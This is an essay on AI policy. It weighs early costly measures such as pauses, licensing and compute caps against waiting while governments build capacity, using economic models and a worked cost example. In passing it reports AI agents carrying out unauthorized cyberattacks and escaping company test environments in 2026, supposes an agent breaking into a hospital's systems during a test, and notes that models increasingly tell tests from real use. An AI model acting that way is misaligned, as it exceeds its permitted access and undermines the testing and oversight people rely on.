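# Acting Early or Keeping Options Open: Why Costly AI Policy Needs Institutions That Learn Quickly

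## Costly measures and evidence that arrives late

A costly intervention is a public measure that imposes large losses on identifiable people or firms. In artificial intelligence, the usual examples are pausing the development of new models, licensing the companies that build them, and capping the computing power those companies may use. These proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop them. Supporters fear that the models will help people carry out attacks or will one day escape human control. Opponents point to the medical and scientific work the models could do, and to foreign rivals who would not stop.

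Neither side can settle the matter with today's evidence. A government may restrict a technology that is safe enough or fail to restrict one that isn't, and in both cases the damage depends on how long it takes to discover the mistake and correct it. The value of a costly measure therefore depends partly on whether a democracy's institutions can notice new information, agree on what it means, act on it and later correct the action.

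### From a reporting duty to a pause

The cheapest measures only gather information. An incident-reporting duty, for example, requires a company to tell the government when one of its systems causes harm or behaves dangerously. Mandatory reporting is among the leading proposals in the United States Congress, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Complying takes some staff time, and if the reports turn out to be useless, Congress can repeal the duty with few lasting effects.

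Audits burden companies more, because an outsider has to see inside the company. The Associated Press reports that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supports legally requiring audits of all frontier developers. An audit doesn't itself stop a company from doing anything, but it can delay a release if the company has to wait for the auditor, and it exposes trade secrets to more people.

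Restrictions are rules that stop or slow an activity. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would let federal authorities block the release of models posing catastrophic risks. A company whose model was blocked would lose the most. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and outlined a law that includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Every frontier developer would face that delay whatever the tests showed, but it would last no more than 90 days for each model.

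Under a licensing system, companies need approval before they can act, whereas a blocking power lets them proceed unless officials find a reason to stop them. An understaffed licensing office can therefore delay every applicant. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would require government authorization to develop or distribute advanced models, and approval before deployment, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Licensing is also hard to dismantle, because it needs an agency (Sanders and Casar propose a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence) and because firms that already hold licences benefit from a barrier that keeps newcomers out.

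The same bill would pause some AI development. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes the House version, which covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations (single arithmetic steps by a computer). Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one, until the new department was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules. During the pause, the threshold would cap computing power. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, a term that covers both AI able to outdo people at most kinds of mental work and AI that could wipe out humanity or strip it of control. An advocacy group called Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier development, and has modelled its campaign on the nuclear freeze movement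 of the 1980s.

Along this range, measures that cost more are mostly harder to reverse, but a pause only partly fits this pattern. Congress could lift one with a single vote and the president's signature, and companies could start training again the next day. But they could not get back the lost months or undo any lead a foreign competitor had gained in the meantime. The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill also has no end date. It lasts until a department is fully staffed, and a president who disliked the department, or a Congress that would not fund it, could leave the posts empty for years.

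### Why the evidence comes late

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" facing governments. AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early risk adopting ineffective or even harmful rules that could become entrenched, but waiting for conclusive evidence leaves society exposed to harm.

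Evidence arrives late for several reasons. Tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use. Developers know what went wrong during training but often don't disclose it. Even a careful synthesis is soon out of date. The evidence in the report by Bengio and colleagues stops at December 2025, when AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. A year later, the Associated Press described frontier models that solve complex, multistep problems independently and expertly.

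Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, writes in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) that the pacing problem arises when a technology affects society too quickly for governments to protect people through laws and regulations. His example is nanotechnology. Some participants in discussions around 2006 insisted that only binding law could govern it, but fifteen years later the United States still had no law specific to the field. Bengio and colleagues write that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement.

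A rule can thus become outdated before it takes effect. Several governments have tied duties to the computing power used to train a model. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers, which a training threshold does not count. The Sanders-Casar bill would have the new department's secretary adjust its threshold every year, but the threshold would still count only the computing power used in training.

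David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a related difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, and by the time the need is plain, change has become expensive and slow. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article, explains that a young technology can still take many forms, and its effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into economic and social life. By then many people depend on the technology, which makes changing it expensive and slow. AI already shows signs of this. A small number of models underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, according to Bengio and colleagues, so a repair after deployment disrupts many users at once. A developer that has published a model's trained parameters for anyone to download cannot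 recall the model.

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours light regulation, treats Collingridge's dilemma as roughly the same as the pacing problem in the Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018). The two overlap, but a faster legislature would solve only the pacing problem. Even a parliament that could pass a law overnight would still not know, early on, which law to pass.

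People also disagree about what follows from the dilemma. Thierer sees it as an implicit case for controlling technologies while they are young, and objects that people who make that case seldom say what the controls should be. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, returned to Collingridge's book and found other remedies. Collingridge recommended making decisions that are easy to correct and keeping several technical options open so that society does not come to rely on one. Economists would call the benefit option value, meaning the value of being able to decide later, when more is known. In his view, a system of many small units leaves far more options than a few very large ones that need specialised and expensive infrastructure. The data centres behind frontier models are large, expensive units of this kind.

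Rules, like technologies, become hard to change once they are in place. Thierer (2022), in *Governing Emerging Technology*, writes of the "near-permanence of regulation". Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, who are far friendlier to regulation than Thierer, observe in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* that consensus on a rule is often so hard to reach that institutions would rather keep the rule than revisit it. They do not conclude that governments should wait, since inaction also shapes how a technology develops. They think the mistake is to assume that a government has only one chance to regulate.

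### Why cost matters

A mistaken rule does little harm if it is easy to comply with. For example, if companies must file incident reports that nobody reads, they waste some hours. In a mistaken pause, investors would lose money, engineers would lose work, and patients might wait longer for a treatment that AI would have helped to find. The investors and engineers would know who was responsible, and they would have good reason to organise against the pause both before and after the vote. The people a pause protects are in a weaker position to defend it, because they rarely learn that it spared them a disaster.

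In the autumn of 2025, the European Commission announced that it would revise the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, which had not yet fully come into force. Commentators saw the influence of the Trump administration, which had pressed for looser rules on large American companies, while civil society groups that had fought for the Act warned against giving up its protections. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser, writing in The Regulatory Review, were uneasy that both sides were so certain. When opponents and defenders are both unwilling to reconsider, new evidence about whether the Act's provisions work has little influence.

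A costly measure therefore needs wider support than a cheap one, or the next government will undo it. In the United States, it needs wide support even to become law. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any AI law must survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes this as an opportunity for modest rules. Someone who thinks the danger is grave and near could find the same requirement alarming.

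A costly measure also needs more evidence, since there is more to lose by being wrong. Bengio and colleagues note that the dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is weakest. That is at the frontier of AI capabilities, where a pause or a licensing regime would apply, so these measures need the most evidence where the least is available. Governments cannot have complete evidence in advance, but they can respond faster when it arrives and correct mistakes sooner.

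### What learning quickly involves

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers during a company's internal test. The government first has to *notice*, and a company with no duty to report may keep quiet. Then someone with technical skill has to *interpret* the event. It may have been a freak result of one badly designed test or a warning shot, a harmful or alarming event short of catastrophe that shows a risk to be real. Next, enough lawmakers or officials have to *agree* on that interpretation and on a remedy, including every person or body whose refusal can stop the measure (a veto point). The government then has to *act* by writing the rule, hiring people to enforce it and bringing it into force. If the rule stops harmless models or misses dangerous ones, the government has to *correct* it.

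The first four steps make up the reaction lag, the time between an event that should change policy and when the changed policy takes effect. Speed at one step does not make up for a standstill at another. An agency with excellent engineers may understand the hospital break-in within a week and then wait two years while a bill sits in committee. Money and staff help a government notice and interpret events, but they do not produce a majority to pass a bill. Haste can also do harm, because a law passed in the week after a scandal may contain errors that take a decade to remove. The fifth step matters most for costly measures, since every month that a mistaken pause stays in force adds to the loss.

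Events in 2026 made this urgent. The Associated Press reports that AI agents carried out unauthorized cyberattacks and that 64% of Americans said in a September poll that AI was developing too fast. The federal response so far has been mostly voluntary commitments, and an executive order rules out mandatory licensing before release. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but with fewer than two-thirds of the seats in either (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Bills ranging from reporting duties to an outright ban await the new Congress, and there is no clear consensus on what a final law should include.

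There are four competing views on what to do. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid overregulation for now while they build capacity, meaning the staff, information channels and legal powers to understand a problem and act on it. Advocates of triggers would set in advance the conditions that call for a specific action, so that people agree on the response before an emergency. Sanders, Casar and campaigners for a halt would restrict development now because they believe companies are building something nobody knows how to control. Thierer and others who distrust early rules would rely on existing law and flexible guidance, and adapt as harms appear.

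## When waiting beats acting, and when it does not

### The value of deciding later

Suppose a government is considering a dam that would earn 10 billion dollars. There is an even chance that the valley it would flood holds something worth 16 billion, such as a mineral deposit. Building now gains 2 billion on average (10 minus half of 16), so a simple count of costs and benefits favours the dam. But a survey team will know by next year what is in the valley. If the government waits and builds only if the team finds nothing, it gains 10 billion half the time and nothing otherwise. That averages 5 billion, less whatever a year's delay costs. The extra 3 billion is the option value of waiting.

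Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument in 1974 about wild land that nobody could restore after development. Even a planner who cares only about average outcomes, not risk, should hesitate to act irreversibly when better information is on its way. Claude Henry reached much the same conclusion that year, showing that planners who replace each uncertain quantity with its average will choose the irreversible course too often.

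Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* applied the idea to companies. A firm that cannot recover the cost of a factory should want more than a small expected profit before it builds, because building gives up the chance to wait and see. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, applies this to firms buying AI systems and shows that greater uncertainty can make waiting more valuable even when the average prospects stay the same. The same is true of the dam. If the valley had a one-in-four chance of holding something worth 32 billion, building now would still gain 2 billion on average, but waiting would gain 7.5 billion.

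Waiting is worth something only if the decision-maker can use what it learns. Tewari relays a warning from management research that an option needs a credible right to act later, a limited loss in the meantime and a real decision at the end. A government that says it is keeping its options open on AI may not meet these conditions. If it could not pass a law next year whatever the evidence showed, it has decided not to act.

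### Two things that cannot be undone

In the dam example, only building is irreversible. Climate policy is harder because acting and waiting both have lasting effects. A country that closes its coal plants early cannot get back the money it spent on them if warming turns out to be mild. If it keeps them open, the carbon dioxide they emit stays in the atmosphere for centuries. Pindyck argued in 2000 that the sunk cost of an environmental policy is a reason to wait, while the permanence of the damage is a reason to act early. Which reason is stronger depends on how large each loss is and how soon better information will come.

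AI policy has the same structure, because companies cannot recover the months lost to a pause, and nobody can recall a published model. Knowledge is even harder to take back. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), the economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo assume that research is irreversible, since people who have learnt to build bombs will always know how.

Opponents of a pause want to keep the option of regulating later, and supporters want to keep the option of never building the system. Since both sides can claim option value, irreversibility alone doesn't settle the argument.

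### A worked example

An invented example shows how much the choice between acting and waiting depends on a government's ability to react. Suppose an AI system will cause a harm of 100 with probability p, and a measure costing 20 would prevent it. Acting now costs 20 whatever happens, while never acting leads to an average harm of 100p. If these were the only choices, the government should act whenever p is above 0.2.

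It can also wait, and act if the danger shows itself. Let x be the chance that it notices a real danger and acts in time. If it does, it pays 20 for the measure, and if it doesn't, it suffers the harm of 100. There is also a 5% chance that, when no danger exists, the government responds to a false alarm and wastes 20. The average cost of waiting is then:

p(20x + 100(1 − x)) + (1 − p)(0.05)(20)

When p = 0.3, waiting costs a capable government (x = 0.9) an average of 9.1, less than half the 20 it would pay to act now. It pays an average of 28 when the danger is real, which contributes 0.3 × 28 = 8.4, and false alarms add 0.7. A weak government (x = 0.3) pays an average of 76 when the danger is real, which raises its total cost of waiting to 23.5, so it would do better to act now. Waiting and acting now cost the same when x is about 0.45.

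People who distrust government usually conclude that it should hold back. In this example, a government that reacts badly has the stronger reason to act early, because it will probably miss its chance later. (A weak government may also design a poor measure, which the example ignores.)

So far, the early measure has been permanent. Suppose instead that the government can lift it if the danger proves unreal, which cuts its cost from 20 to 8. If lifting is certain in that case, acting now has a 30% chance of costing 20 and a 70% chance of costing 8, for an average of 11.6. If the chance of lifting is 50%, the average is 15.8. (For simplicity, a false alarm still costs the full 20.) Early action now looks much better for the weak government, whose cost of waiting is still 23.5. The capable government should still wait, but waiting now saves it less. Waiting is better only if x is above 0.62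 when the chance of lifting is 50%, and above 0.80 when lifting is certain.

The ability to learn therefore matters to both choices. A government needs much the same staff and information to recognise a real danger as to recognise a false alarm. If the chance of lifting equals x, waiting costs less only when both are above about 0.69. A government with a value of 0.9 for both should wait, at a cost of 9.1, and one with a value of 0.3 for both should act now, at a cost of 17.5.

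The sums come out differently at p = 0.1:

| What the government does | Average cost at p = 0.3 | Average cost at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Never acts | 30 | 10 |
| Acts now, measure permanent | 20 | 20 |
| Acts now, lifting a coin toss | 15.8 | 14.6 |
| Acts now, lifting certain | 11.6 | 9.2 |
| Waits, x = 0.9 | 9.1 | 3.7 |
| Waits, x = 0.3 | 23.5 | 8.5 |

A permanent early measure is now the worst choice, at twice the cost of doing nothing. Even the weak government should wait rather than adopt one, whatever the value of x. If an early measure is certain to be lifted when the danger is unreal, acting now costs slightly less than never acting, but it beats waiting only when x is below about 0.21. Only a government that nearly always misses real dangers but always recognises unreal ones would meet both conditions. A fixed end date comes close to certain lifting, since the measure ends without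 anyone having to recognise that the danger is unreal, but the measure also ends when the danger is real.

### What the example leaves out

Experts dispute p, and a government may have to choose without an agreed figure. The dispute matters less when the government is better able to react. Waiting costs the weak government less than a permanent early measure only if p is below about 0.25, but for the capable government the limit is about 0.70. Two officials who put p at 0.1 and 0.6 could therefore agree to wait if they both trusted the government to react in time. If they both thought x was 0.3, one would want to wait and the other to act at once. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (2023) considers a similar problem, in which a planner must decide when to adopt a policy with only partial information about the future social and economic costs of pollution.

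The size of the harm matters as much as its probability. If the harm is 1,000 instead of 100, the loss from waiting is 36.1 at p = 0.3 even for the capable government, and it should act now. Many people who want a ban on superintelligence fear human extinction, and for them 100 is far too low, so they can accept the arithmetic and still reject waiting.

Rivals abroad can weaken the case for acting early. Suppose half the time a foreign company would cause the same harm despite the measure. At p = 0.3, acting now would cost 35, with 20 for the measure and 15 for the harm it fails to prevent, compared with 30 for doing nothing.

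A government may also get several chances to act before the harm occurs. If the weak government had three independent chances, each with x = 0.3, its probability of acting in time would be about 66%. Even with three chances of a false alarm, waiting would cost about 16.2, which is less than acting now. But the chances are rarely independent. If the same Senate minority blocks a bill each time, the third attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first.

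Finally, a measure may cost more later, as Collingridge warned. Doubling the cost of late action to 40 raises the capable government's cost of waiting from 9.1 to 15.2. Waiting then still costs less than adopting a permanent measure now (20), but more than adopting one the government could be sure of lifting (11.6).

### Whether waiting teaches anything

The example treats x as a fixed number and doesn't specify where the information comes from. Formal models of AI regulation assume different sources, and so lead to opposite advice about speed.

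*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy of many sectors, where each can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster happens, the damage is proportional to the technology's capability, and some sectors that switched cannot switch back.

A planner acting for society should switch a sector to a new technology only when the extra output it gains now exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. That expected loss is the product of the probability that the technology is disastrous, the rate at which the disaster would then arrive, the chance that the sector cannot switch back, and the size of the loss if it can't. As years pass without a disaster, the probability that the technology is disastrous falls and more sectors can safely switch, starting with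 those where the potential damage is lowest. Adoption typically starts slowly and then speeds up.

In their numerical example, the planner starts with a 20% probability of disaster. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half the sectors using the technology cannot switch back. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the planner's estimate falls from 20% to about 8%. The planner takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%. Companies in the model adopt the technology faster than the planner would because they bear only part of the damage, which gives the government a reason to slow them down.

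These long delays depend on the assumption that society learns as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They acknowledge that people might also learn from early use, but leave that case to later research.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of society using AI, so society learns nothing about harms if nobody uses AI.

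Suppose, in this model, that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if it is harmful, also does damage of 4. The planner gives a 30% chance that it is harmful and counts the second period at 90% of its value. Full use in the first period loses 0.2 on average, because the expected damage is 1.2 and the benefit is only 1. A planner who could learn nothing would therefore not adopt AI. But full use reveals whether AI is harmful. If it is, the planner withdraws it. If it isn't, society gains another 1 in the second period. At a 70% chance, that gain is worth 0.63 today, which is more than the expected loss of 0.2, so the planner should adopt AI.

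This result assumes that the planner can reverse the adoption. If it can't, an optimistic planner who would otherwise adopt AI in full should slow down, while a somewhat pessimistic one may still want a little early use to learn. Gans also considers "lab learning", in which researchers can discover harms without anyone using the technology. This removes the reason to hurry. If adoption is irreversible as well, an optimistic planner should delay, as Acemoglu and Lensman found.

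The right assumption depends on the harm. Gans thinks laboratory evidence works for drugs and building codes, where the thing tested behaves the same way outside the laboratory, but works less well when people change their behaviour in response, as students do when a chatbot can write their essays. Bengio and colleagues report that pre-release tests on frontier models are unreliable, which supports his view. But Gans has in mind harms such as job losses, misinformation and weaker cybersecurity, which he describes as not unprecedented. A society can suffer some of these harms, learn from them and withdraw the system, whereas the first clear sign of an extinction risk might be the catastrophe itself.

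Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption has a different weakness when applied to frontier models. In their model, the chance that the technology is disastrous is fixed, and years without a disaster help to reveal it. But developers keep replacing their AI models with more capable ones, and five years without a disaster from weak models may be little help in judging a much stronger one.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. Scaling up a technology produces information but cannot be reversed, while waiting may produce information but delays the benefits. They propose an adaptive speed limit, under which the regulator uses the evidence so far to cap how far a company may scale up in each period. They prove that this limit gives society the best guaranteed outcome even if the company knows more than the regulator and cares less about the harm. It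 is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's proof doesn't determine how tight the limit should be, and they leave that to democratic debate. They consider the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments premature in hindsight, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and further scaling had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, before the public learned of that summer's unauthorized cyberattacks by AI agents. Those attacks weaken the first reason but fit the second, since people discovered what the agents would do by running them.

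There are other ways to go forward in stages. Acemoglu and Lensman consider a regulatory sandbox in which sectors with little potential for damage adopt the technology freely while the rest wait until a set date. Tewari suggests that companies run small pilots before committing, but a pilot beats plain waiting only if what the company learns is worth more than the pilot costs. The same test applies to a government that allows a limited release to learn from it, which also requires someone to collect the results.

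### What a delay costs

Acemoglu and Lensman find that a more promising technology can deserve more caution. When potential damages are large, a higher growth rate should eventually slow adoption, because a more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong. Fast growth also puts most of the benefits far in the future, so a short delay loses little of their total value. When damages are small compared with output, faster growth should instead speed up adoption.

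The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks delay is far more harmful, because people die while they wait. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. He counts only the interests of people alive now and assumes they have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence went well, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A launch with probability r of killing everyone would therefore raise life expectancy if (1 − r) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which means any r below about 97%.

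The 97% limit depends almost entirely on the figure of 1,400 years. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the same calculation gives a limit of one third. The calculation also concerns average lifespan and does not show that a 97% risk would be acceptable. Bostrom then allows for people who value the next ten years more than ten years in the distant future, which makes longer waits worthwhile.

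His next model calculates the best time to launch when safety research lowers the risk over time. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the fall in risk outweighs the chance of dying in the meantime. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and research removes a tenth of what remains each year, the best wait under his basic equations is about nine years, by which time the risk is just under 19%. The best wait is shorter when progress is very fast or very slow, because researchers either remove most of the risk early or reduce it too little to justify the deaths. For most starting points, the best delay is no more than a few years.

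Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers have built a system capable enough to matter, when researchers can study it directly. In many of his scenarios, it is best to reach that stage quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment, rather than pause development immediately.

Acemoglu and Lensman disagree with Bostrom about delay because they count different people. In their model, one household lives forever and still collects the benefits after a delay, whereas in Bostrom's, someone who dies during the delay gets none of them. Bostrom also gives no weight to future generations. If he did, extinction would be a far greater loss than the lives of people now alive, while a delay of some decades would take little from those born later. He notes that on that view, his earlier work found even very long delays could be best if they reduced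 existential risk. In the online introduction to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he left that analysis out because the text was already too long, and that other factors matter to an overall judgement. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, takes the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

### Planners who react at once

The economists' models leave out the reaction lag, including the time it takes to win legislators' support and pass a bill. After a disaster in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the planner immediately switches back every sector that can switch. Gans's planner withdraws a harmful system at the start of the next period, and Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator adjusts the limit as soon as evidence arrives.

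This matters most for Gans, whose case for early use depends on being able to stop. In the numerical example above, adopting AI to learn about it was worth 0.43 overall. Suppose the government discovers the harm but sometimes fails to withdraw the system, so that society suffers the damage again in the second period. If the government fails more than about 53% of the time, early adoption is no longer worthwhile. A regulator who accepts Gans's theory of learning could therefore still reject his advice because they doubt that Congress would act.

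One of Bostrom's models includes safety tests, which allow a system to launch earlier if it keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. He notes that the value of the tests depends crucially on whether decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. He also lists ways a pause could go wrong, but doesn't estimate how likely each one is. If a pause comes too early and seems pointless, people may refuse to pause again when it would help. A pause may also become a permanent ban. He thinks this is more likely when a government imposes a moratorium after a mass campaign against AI than when the leading company pauses on its own, because the company's pause ends once a competitor catches up.

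The dispute about learning also affects whether a government would ever lift a pause. If Acemoglu and Lensman are right that time alone brings evidence, researchers can find out during a pause on development whether the danger is real, and the government can then lift it. If Gans is right, a pause may cut off the evidence that would justify lifting it. In the worked example at p = 0.3, an early measure costs 11.6 if the government is certain to lift it and 20 if the government never does. If the measure is never lifted, waiting costs less for any government with x above 0.45, instead of only for those above 0.80.

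## The case for building government capacity before restricting

Winter and Bullock, researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, want governments to prepare for costly measures before deciding whether to adopt any. In the worked example, they want to raise x, the chance that a government notices a real danger and acts in time.

### From four assumptions to a strategy

Their argument starts from four assumptions:

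1. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, could really arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how society should handle them.
3. A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
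4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they cannot wait until the systems exist.

The second assumption is Winter and Bullock's reason for not writing detailed rules now. Governments have a poor record of predicting technology. They cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which regulated home taping shortly before the personal computer made most of it irrelevant. The third assumption is their answer to libertarians. They grant that overregulation of nuclear power probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people went on breathing dirtier air. But almost nobody thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons, and if AI has comparable military uses, governments will eventually step in. An unprepared government might then impose harsh rules that hurt the industry without protecting anyone.

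Hence their advice to hold off and build capacity, with measures that cost taxpayers money but hardly slow companies down.

The argument is weakest where it moves from uncertainty to holding off on restrictions, since uncertainty is equally a reason to fear the technology. Winter and Bullock rely here on a rule of thumb that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run, and they admit that it is almost as rough as the precautionary principle they reject. They also doubt that restrictions in democracies would make a catastrophe less likely, because authoritarian states would continue the research. Someone who finds neither point convincing could accept all four assumptions and still want a pause. Writing in April 2026, Winter and Bullock argue that such people should still support building capacity, because an international ban had no realistic chance of becoming law soon.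 Sanders and Casar have since introduced their bill for a pause, but it would still have to survive a presidential veto.

### Is almost any spending justified?

The strategy is "radical" because Winter and Bullock want governments to spend almost unlimited money, effort and political capital on it. They write that even if there were a 95% chance that the money for a measure would be wasted, the other 5% would justify the cost a thousand times over.

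The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced models for the United States government. Watney, in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, estimates that a CAISI able to carry out the Trump administration's own AI plan would cost about 84 million dollars a year. With a 5% chance of success, a year's funding breaks even if success is worth 1.68 billion dollars. If an AI disaster would cost 10 trillion dollars, CAISI would break even if it succeeded in reducing the probability of the disaster by only about one in 6,000, which seems modest. For a return of a thousand to one, it would have to reduce the probability by nearly 17 percentage points, which is a lot for one office.

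The claim is therefore sound for budgets of this size, but it doesn't justify almost unlimited spending. An office that spent 84 billion dollars a year would need the same 17-point reduction to break even. The spending limit is much higher for people who fear extinction.

Some other resources are harder to expand than money. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, by Winter and Bullock's own count, so political capital used on one AI bill may not be available for another. Engineers who know frontier models are also scarce, and working on a measure that turns out to be useless keeps them from more useful work. The 95% figure also doesn't account for the harm a failed measure could do. If a new power had a 5% chance of doing good and a 1% chance of doing five times as much damage, its expected value would be zero even before counting its cost.

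Capacity is also worth less if nobody acts on what it reveals. Suppose a government has a 50% chance of recognising a danger and, once it has, a 60% chance of acting in time. Its chance of doing both, x, is then 0.3, as for the weak government in the worked example. If better staff and information made recognition certain, x would rise to 0.6. At p = 0.3, the cost of waiting would fall from 23.5 to 16.3, below the cost of a permanent early measure (20). But if a deadlocked legislature had only a 10% chance of acting in time, the same improvement would raise x only from 0.05 to 0.1. Waiting would still cost 28.3, more than the early measure, so the government should take that measure if it gets the chance.

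### What each tool adds

Several of the tools help a government notice a danger. Companies can give an agency confidential reports on things they would not publish, such as the results of internal safety tests. The Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule under President Biden, and Winter and Bullock estimate that it would have required about five companies to each send roughly one email every few months. The companies suggested changes but did not object to the basic idea. The department abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

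Public disclosure lets academics, journalists and campaigners find problems an agency missed, but it can expose trade secrets. Winter and Bullock therefore propose that companies send sensitive details to the government and publish the rest. Auditors would check whether a company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it.

Whistleblower protection helps officials learn what a company leaves out of its reports. It matters most when a company has done something dangerous but legal. Winter and Bullock's example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Releasing such a model without warning would probably have been legal, so an employee who warned officials could not have claimed to be reporting a crime. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect employees who report "substantial and specific" dangers to public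 safety, even if no one has broken the law.

The case for compulsory reports grew stronger in the summer of 2026, after AI agents escaped from company test environments. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, Winter and Bullock's institute, said that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory incident reporting and the ability to investigate serious incidents.

Other tools help the government interpret what it learns. An agency that tests models itself gets results it can trust and trains its staff in the process. Winter and Bullock want Congress to establish CAISI in law and expand its mandate. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, gets about ten times as much money. They consider hiring the most important tool, and want governments to employ more experts than they currently need so that some are available in an emergency. Because private employers can pay many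 times a government salary, Winter and Bullock also suggest a reserve corps of outside experts. Agencies also need channels for sharing secrets with each other and with allies before a crisis, because officials could not set them up in a few days.

Securing model weights (a model's trained parameters) protects the government's ability to act. A company that discovers a dangerous capability before release can hold the model back, but this achieves little if a foreign government has already stolen the weights. Winter and Bullock propose voluntary security standards, but would make compliance a condition of federal grants and contracts. A company that depends on those contracts would have little choice but to comply.

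### Rules that are hard to change

In the summer of 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have placed safety duties on developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek had a leading reasoning model. The final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock argue that the bill's threshold would already have been more or less obsolete, and that changing it would have required a new law. They would let an agency define which models a law covers, because an agency can revise a definition much faster than a legislature.

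The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, since the 6 million covers only the final run. The bill's history also shows why legislators write fixed numbers into laws. Earlier versions had a definition that was easier to update, and Winter and Bullock think the cost threshold was probably meant to assure start-ups that the law would never reach them. A threshold that an agency can lower gives no such assurance, so a more flexible bill may lose some support.

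Their second example is a proposal in Congress to bar states from enforcing almost any law on AI for ten years. A budget bill included this moratorium in June 2025. The final version would have lasted five years, exempted some laws, and applied only to states that accepted certain federal broadband funds. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

Winter and Bullock think that federal law should eventually replace many state laws. But since Congress passes so few bills, it probably would not have repealed the moratorium or passed a federal AI law to fill the gap. They add that Congress had never blocked nearly all state laws on a new technology before deciding how to regulate it. They would have Congress wait to see which state laws prove burdensome and then override those.

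A supporter of the moratorium could answer that state laws are also hard to remove, and that a Congress unable to repeal a moratorium may not be able to override a bad state law either. Winter and Bullock concede that this step-by-step approach will be difficult, but reply that Congress usually overrides state laws as part of a broader federal law, so a single bill could set a national disclosure rule and replace the state versions.

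### How much evidence a rule needs

In his veto message, Newsom wrote that AI regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that year that policymakers should hold risks to a high standard of evidence before adopting "highly committal" policies. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied that such a standard can block rules that would produce the evidence.

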